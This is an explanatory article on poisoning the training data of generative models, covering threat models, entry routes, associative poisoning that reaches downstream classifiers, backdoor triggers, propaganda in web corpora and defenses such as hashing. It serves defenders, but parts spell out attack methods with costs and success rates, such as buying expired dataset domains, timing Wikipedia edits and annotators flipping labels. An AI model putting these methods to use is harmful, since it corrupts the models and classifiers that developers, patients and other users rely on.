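# How Attackers Can Poison the Training Data of Generative Models, and How the Bias Reaches Classifiers Trained on Their Output

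## What a training-data threat model covers

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or sound resembling the examples it learned from. ChatGPT does this for text and Stable Diffusion for images. The model's training corpus is all the data it learns from, at every stage of training. Developers collect much of that data from people they have never met, such as web page writers, paid annotators, users who rate answers, and research groups that share datasets.

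Some of those people may have reasons to interfere. Poisoning means deliberately changing training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The practice is older than generative AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) traces the first poisoning attacks to work on computer-worm detection in 2006 and spam filtering in 2008. The report, numbered AI 100-2, is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on AI.

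A threat model for training data records which attackers a defender has decided to worry about, which data those attackers can reach, what they know about the model, and what they want from it. It also records the defender's assumptions about their own procedures, for instance that somebody compares a downloaded file with the original.

### From collected data to a classifier

Large generative models learn in stages, and the data for each stage comes from different people. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from an enormous collection of data, mostly scraped from the web, by predicting one part of the data from another. The examples are unlabeled, and there are too many for anyone to read them all. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that the most efficient training of a language model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) may take 11 trillion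 tokens, or word fragments.

Fine-tuning comes next, on a much smaller and better dataset. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, people wrote ideal answers for the model to imitate. They also compared answers the model had produced, and a second model learned from these comparisons, called preference data, to predict which answers people would prefer. Further training pushed the main model towards answers that the second model scored highly. Image and audio generators also go through pretraining and fine-tuning, though a small image generator may train on one dataset in a single run.

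Developers can also train on synthetic data, meaning data that a generative model produced, often for privacy reasons. For example, a hospital that cannot share its patients' scans may be able to share generated scans that resemble them. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) lists medical imaging among the fields that now use synthetic datasets. Usually, one team trains a generator on real images, uses it to produce new ones, then labels and releases them. Another team uses the released images to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as "diseased" and "healthy". A classifier trained on synthetic data is called a downstream classifier.

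The people who build a classifier from a generator's output may never see the real images the generator was trained on. If someone has tampered with those images, the damage reaches the classifier through the patterns the generator learned, and the classifier's builders have no poisoned file to find. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other US, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, similarly warns that bad data can compromise both the model trained on it and any later model built on that one.

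### What poisoning is for

An attacker may only want to make the model worse. Mohus and colleagues describe an attack that alters pixel values so that an image generator learns unimportant detail instead of meaningful features. All of the generator's output deteriorates, which makes the attack less useful to anyone who wants to avoid detection.

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a word or phrase that removes a language model's restrictions when a user types it. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing can miss the backdoor. They also keep a separate class, targeted poisoning, for attacks on a model's responses to particular queries, but the distinction is unclear because their example of targeted poisoning also involves a trigger word.

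The remaining aim is to shift an association, which is how much more or less often two features occur together than they would by chance. Mohus and colleagues call their version associative poisoning. It changes how often two features occur together without changing how often each one occurs overall. For example, an attacker could make a disease appear mostly in images of women without changing the number of women or the number of patients with the disease. Each generated image can still look good.

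These aims make different demands on the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks on classifiers require control over both the training data and, later, the input that carries the trigger. Shifting an association requires control over only the training data. Because the shift needs no trigger, it affects everyone who uses the generator's output, and a defender who looks only for triggers would miss it.

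### Describing an attacker

NIST's taxonomy classifies an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle that is attacked, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. When the target is a generative model's training data, the first two are already known, so the threat model has to specify the other three.

An attacker's access may be limited to adding records or to altering existing ones. In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes an image but does not control its label. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know the data, the model's design and its settings, through grey-box to black-box, where they know little or nothing. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but Vassilev and colleagues defend them as a way to test a system against the worst case. The attacker's goal should be specific enough that a test could show whether they reached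 it.

For example, in the threat model of *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), the attacker is relatively unskilled, has little money, and can change what a small number of web addresses return. The attacker knows which addresses the dataset uses, because its maintainers publish the list, but has no inside knowledge. The attacker cannot change the captions or the list of addresses. The goal is to make a model give the attacker's chosen result for some chosen input.

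The same threat model contains two assumptions about the defenders. People who download a dataset from a list of addresses do not check that their copy matches the original, and the curators of a dataset such as Wikipedia need some time to notice a malicious edit. Stating these assumptions is useful because each suggests a different defense.

Mohus and colleagues assume a grey-box attacker, who knows the dataset but not the model or how the developer trains it. The attacker can choose any features, modify samples, and then make the altered dataset available to the victim, which is much more access than the owner of a few web domains has. The attacker wants the association to appear in the generated data without the model's performance or the frequency of the chosen features revealing the change. Whether associative poisoning is possible through a given source depends on what an outsider can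 change in that source.

### The four entry routes

An entry route is a way for an attacker to get data into a training corpus. Mohus and colleagues list four:

1. Open data collection. The developer gathers material from public places, chiefly the web, and the attacker puts something there for the developer to gather.
2. Crowdsourcing. The developer invites many people to supply or label data, and the attacker is one of them, or several.
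3. Tainted releases. The attacker openly publishes a dataset with poisoned content in it, and the developer downloads it. Models can carry poison in the same way, so the term covers both here.
4. Insider or illicit access. An insider has legitimate access to the data or the training systems and misuses it. An intruder gets similar access by breaking in or by using someone else's password.

The list is useful because it sorts attackers by their relationship to the developer, and the available controls depend on that relationship. A web author never deals with the developer, while an annotator has at least an account, a dataset publisher has a name and perhaps a reputation, and an insider has a login. The developer can dismiss an employee or suspend an annotator, but it has no similar power over the owner of a web page.

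Controlling the training itself would let an attacker do more than tampering with the data, but Mohus and colleagues argue that developers often hand training to institutions or companies that guard the process closely. Breaking into one of these tends to require a method made for that single target. Data is easier to reach because crowdsourcing projects and open datasets are set up to accept contributions and share them.

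A threat model for training data should include backdoors. Mohus and colleagues write that all existing backdoor attacks on generative models assume access to the training process or control over it, which is too broad. The claim fits the attacks on image generators that they review, which change the loss function (the formula that measures a model's errors during training) or need matched pairs of clean and altered images, but it does not fit attacks on language models. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors that enter through poisoned training data alone, including the preference data that people supply, and Mohus and colleagues themselves cite a finding that roughly 250 documents can be enough to manipulate a language model.

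The fact that attackers can reach the data also doesn't prove that any have done so. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, and complained that hundreds of papers had simply assumed the attacker had access.

### What the official taxonomies name

Defenders often have to map a threat model onto an official scheme for an auditor or a customer. One such scheme is NIST's report. Another is *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attack techniques against AI that the US non-profit MITRE keeps up to date; the details below come from its July 2026 release. The third is the NSA's guidance for organisations that use AI in their daily work. All three address each of the four routes, but in different terms and unequal depth.

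| Entry route | Vassilev and colleagues, for NIST | MITRE | NSA and partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open data collection | Scraped web data; attackers who buy domains on a dataset's address list | Expired domains on a dataset's address list | Web-scale datasets |
| Crowdsourcing | Fine-tuning and preference data from many human participants | Labelling services; manipulated feedback | Data that third parties collect or curate |
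| Tainted releases | Maliciously designed pretrained models | Poisoned datasets and models on public repositories | Third-party datasets and foundation models |
| Insider or illicit access | Insider threats, marked "not shown" on a map of a model's life cycle | Stolen credentials; direct access to a training pipeline | Insider threats and malicious network activity |

The NSA and its partners are the most explicit about insiders. They write that an organisation must protect data against insider threats and network intruders from the moment it takes the data in. Their wording on crowdsourcing is more general, although a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), notes that the outside datasets they discuss may be crowdsourced.

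An earlier version of MITRE's *Poison Training Data* covered changes to a dataset's contents or labels. The 31 July 2026 revision also covers removing samples and manipulating feedback or data collection. It therefore includes people who never touch a stored dataset, such as users who rate a chatbot's answers in bad faith. MITRE also grades each technique by maturity. It rates training-data poisoning as a whole "Realized" and the publication of poisoned datasets "Demonstrated", a more cautious grade.

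None of these schemes sorts attacks mainly by entry route. NIST sorts them by system type and the attacker's objective, so one practice can appear in several places. In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) complain that these overlaps make the taxonomy harder for practitioners to use. Their single category of data poisoning corresponds to five NIST entries. ATLAS numbers can also change quickly, so citations need to include the release. The guide lists the publication of poisoned datasets as AML.T0019, but in the July 2026 release it is AML.T0115.000.

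NIST's index has no separate entry for associative poisoning, so the general entry for data poisoning would have to cover it. A defender who checks every attack named in the index could still have no test for a shifted association.

### Taking the inventory

Threat modelling therefore covers the data first and the codes later. The team starts by making a table with one row for every data source. Labels and captions need their own rows if they come from different people than the images do. Fine-tuning sets, preference data and any synthetic data also need their own rows. For each row, the team records five things.

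1. Who can write to the source. This means every account with the power to add, change or delete, whoever is supposed to be using it. As MITRE points out, a stolen credential may bring write access to the files a developer trains on.
2. When they can write. The owner of a web domain can replace an image at any time until the developer downloads it, possibly years after the dataset's maintainer looked at it. With a snapshot of Wikipedia, the useful moment for an attacker may be the few minutes before the copy is taken.
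3. Which fields they can change. In a dataset of captioned images, one person may control the picture and quite another the text.
4. Whether the copy is fixed. Some datasets are snapshots, with the content included. Others are only lists of addresses, and what each user gets depends on the day of the download. LAION-5B, a list of five billion image addresses with captions, is of the second sort, as Carlini and colleagues explain.
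5. Who checks the source, and for what. "The publisher" is an acceptable entry, provided the team also writes down what the publisher looks for, or that it does not know.

The fourth answer depends largely on cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. The NSA and its partners recommend hashes for stored and transmitted data, a digital signature from whoever makes each revision, and a log that can be added to but not altered. These measures let a team find out what changed and whose signature is on the change. They don't show whether the data was sound at the start, because a poisoned file has a hash like any other.

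The same guidance advises organisations to consider requiring a formal statement from suppliers that their data is free of known compromised material. These certificates need equally careful reading, because they cover only known problems, and a supplier who has never looked for any could sign in good faith.

### An example: 10,000 chest images

In an invented case, a team trains an image generator on 10,000 chest images and releases labeled synthetic images so that others can train a diagnostic classifier. Each real image comes with the patient's sex and a diagnosis for one disease. Half of these images show women, and half carry a positive diagnosis.

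A feature's marginal probability is how often it occurs, regardless of the other features. Here it is one half for each feature. A joint probability is how often a given combination of two features occurs. Sex and diagnosis are independent in this corpus, meaning that knowing a patient's sex gives no clue to whether they are ill, so each of the four combinations accounts for a quarter of the images, or 2,500. Real patients are unlikely to divide so evenly, but the even split makes any later distortion easy to see.

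The images come from three sources, and some of the labels come from a fourth. The team then puts everything into one shared folder, which needs its own row in the threat model because people can write to it too.

| Source | Who can write | When | Which fields | Copy fixed? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images from a published list of web addresses | Owners of the web domains | Until the team downloads | Image | No | Nobody |
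| 4,000 images from an open dataset | Its publisher, or anyone with the publisher's password | Until the team downloads | Image, sex, diagnosis | Yes, by hash | The publisher, by an unknown method |
| 5,000 images from a hospital archive | Hospital staff | Until export | Image, sex | Yes, by hash | The hospital's records office |
| Diagnoses for the 6,000 web and hospital images, from a crowdsourcing platform | Annotators | During labelling | Diagnosis | Yes, after delivery | A radiologist, who re-reads one in 20 |
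| The assembled corpus of 10,000 images, in a shared folder | The team's engineers, or anyone with their passwords | Until training ends | All | No | Nobody |

The threat in the last row is the worst because someone with access to the folder can change any field of any image. The hashes on the open dataset and the hospital export will not help unless someone checks them again before training. Teams are also most likely to leave out this row, since they do not think of their own folder as a source. A team could remove most of this risk with little effort by hashing the whole folder once it is complete, storing the hashes where the engineers cannot alter them, and checking the folder against them just before training.

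The annotators can write only the diagnosis, but they can often tell from a chest image whether the patient is a woman, so they can link diagnosis to sex. One or more annotators could mark some healthy women as ill and an equal number of ill men as healthy, which would leave the total numbers of positive diagnoses and of women unchanged. The radiologist who re-reads one label in 20 might well find some of these errors and attribute them to carelessness, unless her form also records the patient's sex.

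## Assessing data collected from the open web

Developers who want web data often start from a published collection. This is either a list of addresses, whose items each user downloads separately, or a snapshot that includes the content. Maintainers publish lists to avoid storage costs, privacy problems and copyright claims. The images behind LAION-5B, for instance, would fill several hundred terabytes. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack on a list, because the user downloads a different picture from the one the maintainer saw.

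A snapshot prevents later changes to a source from altering the data, but it also preserves whatever was wrong when the curator made it. If someone vandalises a Wikipedia article and an editor repairs it ten minutes later, a snapshot taken in between keeps the vandalised version. Carlini and colleagues call it frontrunning when an attacker deliberately times an edit so that the snapshot captures it before it is repaired.

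### Expired domains and timed edits

When the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can buy it. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues checked every domain in ten image datasets to see which had expired and which of those were for sale. Older datasets tended to have a larger share of their images on expired domains. The share was 6.48% for PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, but only 0.71% for LAION-400M, from 2021. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images, because some domains had expired while its makers were collecting it, which took nearly a year.

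Old addresses are a risk only if people still download from them, so the team bought six expired domains per dataset, returned an error message instead of images, and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if the visitor requested at least 90% of that dataset's addresses on the team's domains and these made up at least half of the visitor's requests to those domains. In six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

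They then tested whether such small amounts could affect CLIP, a model that matches images with text and that Stable Diffusion's safety filter relies on. The team chose ten pictures and a wrong label for each. For each picture, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset. They chose images whose domains were for sale and whose captions already contained the wrong label, so the attacker didn't need to change any captions. After training, the model gave the wrong label to 60% of the pictures. In a second test with ten harmless pictures, the safety filter flagged 90% as unsafe. These figures are rough because each comes from one training run and ten pictures. CLIP doesn't generate images itself, so the test doesn't show how much buying the same domains could change a generator's output.

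Malicious edits are harder to keep on Wikipedia, because editors undo most vandalism quickly. However, the process that makes Wikipedia's snapshots followed a published schedule and copied the articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. An attacker has to make the edit before the article is copied, but late enough that no editor removes it first. The team used 18 months of records on how fast editors undo changes to calculate the chance of meeting both conditions for each English article, then averaged the results. With the best timing, a malicious edit would get into the snapshot for 6.5% of articles.

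The researchers made no edits themselves, and where the timing was uncertain they assumed the worst for the attacker. They also allowed only one attempt per article, so an attacker who kept trying on a few chosen articles might do better. However, they ignored account bans and edit limits, which would stop most people long before they had vandalised thousands of articles. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Of these, 22 were easier to poison than English, because the process copies a small Wikipedia faster and more predictably. Multilingual models also tend to depend more on Wikipedia than English ones.

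Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had already bought domains for this purpose. They searched for domains that had changed hands after a dataset's release and now returned different images. In Conceptual Captions 3M, a list of 3.3 million captioned images, they found one such domain, but its new owner was a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, they found 183 million altered images by August 2022 but no domain that looked malicious. However, they could inspect only a sample of a few thousand LAION-400M domains, and their method there could miss images designed to resemble the originals.

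Some maintainers have since responded, and six of the ten datasets now come with image hashes, which the most popular download program can check. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. When a reviewer objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked them.

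Wikipedia has also become less important in text corpora. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the training words for BERT, an early language model. In Dolma 3, a recent open corpus, it supplies 0.067% of the documents, while 97% come from Common Crawl, a regularly updated public archive of the web. An attacker who wants to get much text into a model's training data through such a corpus has to place it on ordinary web pages, without knowing which pages the developer will keep.

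### How often a planted comment reaches the corpus

One way to put text on other people's pages is to comment on them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the inclusion probability for comments, meaning the chance that content placed on a web page ends up in the finished training corpus. Their attacker posts comments automatically, has no access to the developer's systems, and can't control which pages a crawler visits. The estimate multiplies three numbers:

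inclusion probability = share of pages with comments × share of comments that text extraction keeps × share of those pages that pass the filters

For the first number they searched 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4%.

The second concerns text extraction, in which a program turns a web page into plain text and discards menus and other clutter. To avoid harming real websites, the team worked on saved pages, replacing the existing comments with question-and-answer pairs of about 37 words. They then ran the extraction program that the makers of Dolma 3 used, which kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

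The third number comes from Dolma 3's filters. A set of rules on matters such as length, repetition and blocked addresses let through 28.8% of the pages. Of these, 40.4% passed a test for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a classifier that scores the quality of the writing. Multiplied together, that makes 5.5%. For 100,000 pages picked at random from the crawl, the sequence looks like this:

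| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 704 |
| English | 40.4% | 284 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

The result is about 0.13% of crawled pages, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Graf and colleagues point out that this is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3. The comparison gives only a rough idea of scale, because Wikipedia's figure is a share of the finished corpus rather than of crawled pages. To reach that many pages, an attacker would have to post on every crawled page that has comments.

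The 0.13% is a share of all 100,000 pages, most of which have no comments and would not be worth an attacker's effort. On a page that does have comments, a posted comment's chance of success is 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 4%. If the page is in English, the chance may be close to 10%, since the language test would then remove almost nothing. Using 0.13% as the success rate of a posted comment therefore understates it by a factor of about 30. The distinction also affects any estimate of what an attack costs, such as the one Graf and colleagues build on the finding that 250 documents can be enough.

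The attack is also harder than it looks, because a page that shows comments may not accept one from a stranger. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, let people post without an account. Websites may also run spam protection that doesn't show in a saved page. The 3.4% estimate needs confirmation, because the separate count found more pages with comments in 100 crawl files than the main estimate had pages of any kind in 200. All the survival rates come from one set of filters, and a commercial developer's could be stricter or looser.

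None of these filters checks for attacks. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time and pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time, a difference Graf and colleagues do not consider meaningful. They also had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. This is probably because the filters score the whole page, so whether a comment survives depends mostly on the article above it.

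An attacker could buy advertising space on thousands of websites at once, but Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Of these slots, 92.9% held only an empty placeholder, because the advertisement loads when a browser runs the page's JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't do. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the slots filled, but the advertisements were in separate frames that text extraction doesn't read. The study didn't cover sponsored articles, which the website's owner publishes as part of the page.

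Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite documents containing four kinds of poison. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, and instructions repeated word for word survived in 1.0%. When the poison paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the harmful content survived in 70.0% of documents but the trigger in only 6.7%. Plain claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting is therefore a fairly good defense against backdoors with odd-looking triggers, but a poor one against ordinary sentences that favor somebody. It also requires running a language model over the entire corpus.

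### What the comments do to a model

Graf and colleagues trained language models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on web text mixed with poison. The poison favored one company over a rival, for instance Boeing over Airbus, and made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a sentence favoring the attacker's company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. For each pair of companies, they used 20 comparisons that had not appeared in training.

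They ran the test twice, first on the base model after pretraining and again after instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good answers. The instruction-tuning data contained no poison. The table shows the difference in percentage points from a clean model of the same size. Clean models chose the attacker's company 51% to 57% of the time.

| Parameters | Base, 0.001% poison | Base, 0.1% poison | Tuned, 0.001% poison | Tuned, 0.1% poison |
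|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Larger base models were no more resistant to poisoning than smaller ones. At the lowest poison rate they were more affected, perhaps because they trained on more text. The largest model trained on about 20 times as many tokens as the smallest, so at the same poison rate its data contained about 20 times as much poison.

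Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, and more of it in the larger models. The effect that remains at 1.3 billion parameters doesn't rise steadily with the poison rate, and with so few test comparisons it is hard to tell from chance. The result also depended on the format of the poison. The figures in the table are for text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. When the team removed the speaker labels, which made the text look more like a normal comment, the largest base model still moved by 18.2 points, but the effect was gone after tuning (−0.3). Current commercial models are far larger, and the trend suggests that such a preference would fade in them too, but the trend comes from only five small models. A team that builds directly on a base model can't count on this fading, because it happens during instruction tuning.

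The poison rates here are percentages of tokens, which are easy to confuse with the inclusion probability, a percentage of pages. If an average page has 750 words, a 37-word comment is about 5% of it. Poisoned comments on 0.13% of a corpus's pages would make up roughly 0.0065% of its words, between the two lowest rates Graf and colleagues tested.

### Retrieval and training

By 2026 several groups were openly trying to feed bad data to AI systems, and others had been accused of it. To judge whether they have poisoned a training corpus, a defender has to know how a false claim reached the chatbot's answer. Many chatbots answer questions by searching the web and summarising the pages they find. This is called retrieval, and it does not change the model. If the operator blocks the page, the claim disappears. A claim that the model learned in training appears without any search, and blocking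 the page does not remove it. According to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), only a full retraining can remove such a claim.

The quickest way to check whether a chatbot's false claim came from poisoned training data is to compare dates, because a model can't have learned from a page newer than its training data. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on his personal website and ranked himself first among technology reporters. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini and other chatbots were repeating it. Despite the title, a delay that short suggests the chatbots found the page through search rather than learned it in training. Asking again with search turned off would be a stronger test.

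The same applies to the best-known success of Reddit's poisoning group, which started in January 2026 and has 46,000 followers. In June, members posted a coordinated story that President Trump had died of rabies, and the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated it for a time, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The article describes the model as having absorbed the story, but the summary later stopped repeating it, so the model more likely retrieved it from the web than learned it in training. The posts could still end up in a future crawl. Reddit told AdNews that it had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments, but it has taken no action against the group, whose content it regards as obvious satire.

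Poison Fountain targets training itself. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes it as a project that asks website owners to hide links in their pages that lead crawlers to an almost endless supply of faulty computer code. Its organisers say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Because the site owners cooperate, the organisers don't need to plant anything in other people's comment sections. But a crawler still has to follow the links, the code has to pass the filters, and a developer who knows the addresses can block them. Large models also tolerate a lot of random error in their training data, as Carlini and colleagues note, so untargeted bugs would probably be needed in large numbers to have an effect. When the project launched, Landymore wrote that it was unclear how many sites would join or how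 easily developers could filter out the code.

### The Pravda network

The most disputed case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in many languages. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported on an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. NewsGuard counted about 150 sites in the network and found false claims from them in 33% of the chatbots' answers. A month earlier, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, had warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, which it called "LLM grooming".

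Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disagreed. From Manchester and Bern, they asked four chatbots 13 questions about Kremlin narratives. According to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. In an Al Jazeera opinion piece, *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, the researchers added that most of the references served to debunk the content, and that they clustered on questions mainstream outlets had hardly covered. The researchers call these gaps data voids. On this view, a chatbot cites a propaganda site because its search finds little else.

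Later, larger audits got different results mainly because they asked different questions. Greene and Shapiro, in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), put 6,000 questions to five models, collecting nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the question came from Kremlin propaganda, and the share was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. The Global Disinformation Index, in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), instead chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Two models each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their 128 answers. Both results are consistent with the data-void explanation, and an auditor could get almost any percentage in between by changing the mix of questions.

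The sources that AI search assistants cite also vary by language. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a report for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, analysed 18,263 answers from these assistants around the Latvian election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states were cited in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, compared with 4.0% of Latvian ones. Most of those citations were to openly Russian state media and institutions, and only 1% were to the Pravda network. The share of answers citing such sources did not increase before the election, and the report attributes the pattern to how the assistants choose sources, not to coordinated interference.

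These studies provide plenty of evidence about retrieval but very little about training. A citation shows that the assistant fetched a page, and a model could have learned from Pravda articles without ever citing one.

The most direct evidence about training comes from DFRLab, which searched Common Crawl. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly crawl covers roughly 2 billion pages, so the site still makes up less than 0.002% of a single crawl. DFRLab tried to test whether a model had learned any of these pages by giving it the opening of an article and checking whether it produced the rest. The test could not settle the question because the model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, had training data only up to December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed.

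DFRLab's tests on older material show that web content reaches models unevenly. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT, of which Common Crawl held at least 17 copies from that year. It could not reproduce anything from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Much of the text from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, never entered the archive because its sites load articles with JavaScript, and the crawler saved the pages without the articles. Press releases on the same sites didn't need JavaScript, and the model could complete some of them.

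This kind of test can produce false negatives. A model may pick up a claim from many articles without being able to recite any single one, so the Doppelgänger result doesn't rule out influence. Even when a model can recite an article, the test doesn't reveal which copy it learned from. DFRLab nevertheless writes that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models. It cites the 250-document result, but that result concerns backdoors, and Pravda articles promote claims rather than plant triggers. *The Digital Poisoners*, from Brandizzi's personal newsletter, reports propaganda in curated training datasets too. That is a reason to check those datasets, but it doesn't show what a model learned from them.

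The evidence is stronger for state media as a whole. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies, including an analysis of state-coordinated media in open training corpora, pretraining experiments and audits of commercial models. It concludes that government control of the media already affects what models say about politics. The audits date from 2023 and 2024, but a follow-up by Messing, a co-author, found that newer models complete memorised phrases from state media at substantially higher rates. Most state media presumably write for people, not for crawlers, so this isn't clearly poisoning, but it does show that propaganda in sufficient volume gets through the filters. Defenders should treat similar success by the Pravda network as possible but unproven.

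### Controls and their costs

When a dataset is distributed as a list of web addresses, the maintainer can include a hash of each item, computed when the item was collected. The download program then discards any item that doesn't match its hash. This stops split-view poisoning completely, provided the hash was computed before the attack and the program checks it. PubFig and another face dataset did include hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that nearly all the download programs didn't check them.

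Checking images against their original hashes can discard much of a dataset. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. Most of the other 1.8 million had presumably changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures, but the hash changes whether an image is resized or replaced. A perceptual hash, which stays the same after small changes, would save many of them. But an attacker can design an image to match a perceptual hash, so it protects against accidental changes more than against attacks. The maintainers of LAION-400M made their hashes optional, and Carlini and colleagues attribute this to users who prefer a more accurate model to a safer one.

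The curator of a snapshot can make its timing harder to exploit, for example by copying pages in random order over a longer period. Editors of English Wikipedia take about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so if the copying took 24 hours, a malicious edit made at a random moment would miss the snapshot for roughly 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24). This assumes that the attacker doesn't use new accounts to restore the edit.

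The other option is to hold the snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the window from five minutes to one day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. This requires little beyond a day's delay, but it depends on editors noticing the malicious edits. It will work less well on articles with little activity and in languages with few moderators, and editors will miss subtle changes that look correct to a human reader.

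Neither option works for Common Crawl, because no editor reviews the pages and no original exists to compare them with. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking whether sources agree there, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. The developer would then lose genuine material that appears on only a few sites. A rule that counts websites would also treat content from the Pravda network as strongly supported, because the network republishes the same content on about 150 sites. The developer therefore has to establish which sources are independent, which is much harder to automate.

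Blocklists require fewer resources. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) excluded domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and also filtered its Russian-language data by topic. A blocklist works only for sites that somebody has already exposed, and filtering by topic can remove honest reporting along with propaganda. Graf and colleagues propose countering planted comments by stripping comments before extraction, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing successive crawls of the same page for new comments, but they didn't test these ideas. Stripping comments would be simple, but it would also remove a lot of ordinary conversation that a language model can learn from.

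Which of these defenses is worth using depends on what the attacker wants. In the invented chest-image corpus, 1,000 of the 10,000 images came from a list of addresses. If that list had changed as much as the one for Conceptual Captions 3M, hashing would leave the team with about 330 of those images. About 1% would be on expired domains, so an attacker who bought all those domains would control about ten images. This could raise the number of ill women from 2,500 to 2,510 at most, which would hardly change the association between sex and disease. The team would do better to download the images once, keep that copy, have the radiologist check all 1,000, and focus the rest of its effort on the annotators, who can change 6,000 diagnoses.

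## Assessing crowdsourced data and user feedback

How much an outsider can do through crowdsourcing depends on the task the developer gives them. The annotators in the chest-image example cannot add or alter images, but they can link disease to sex by changing diagnoses.

| Contributor | What they can change | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators | Labels, and rankings of a model's outputs | They see only their own share of the items |
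| Volunteers | Whole samples, such as a question and its answer | Project maintainers may review what they send |
| Product users | Ratings, choices between outputs, accepted suggestions | The model writes the text that they rate |

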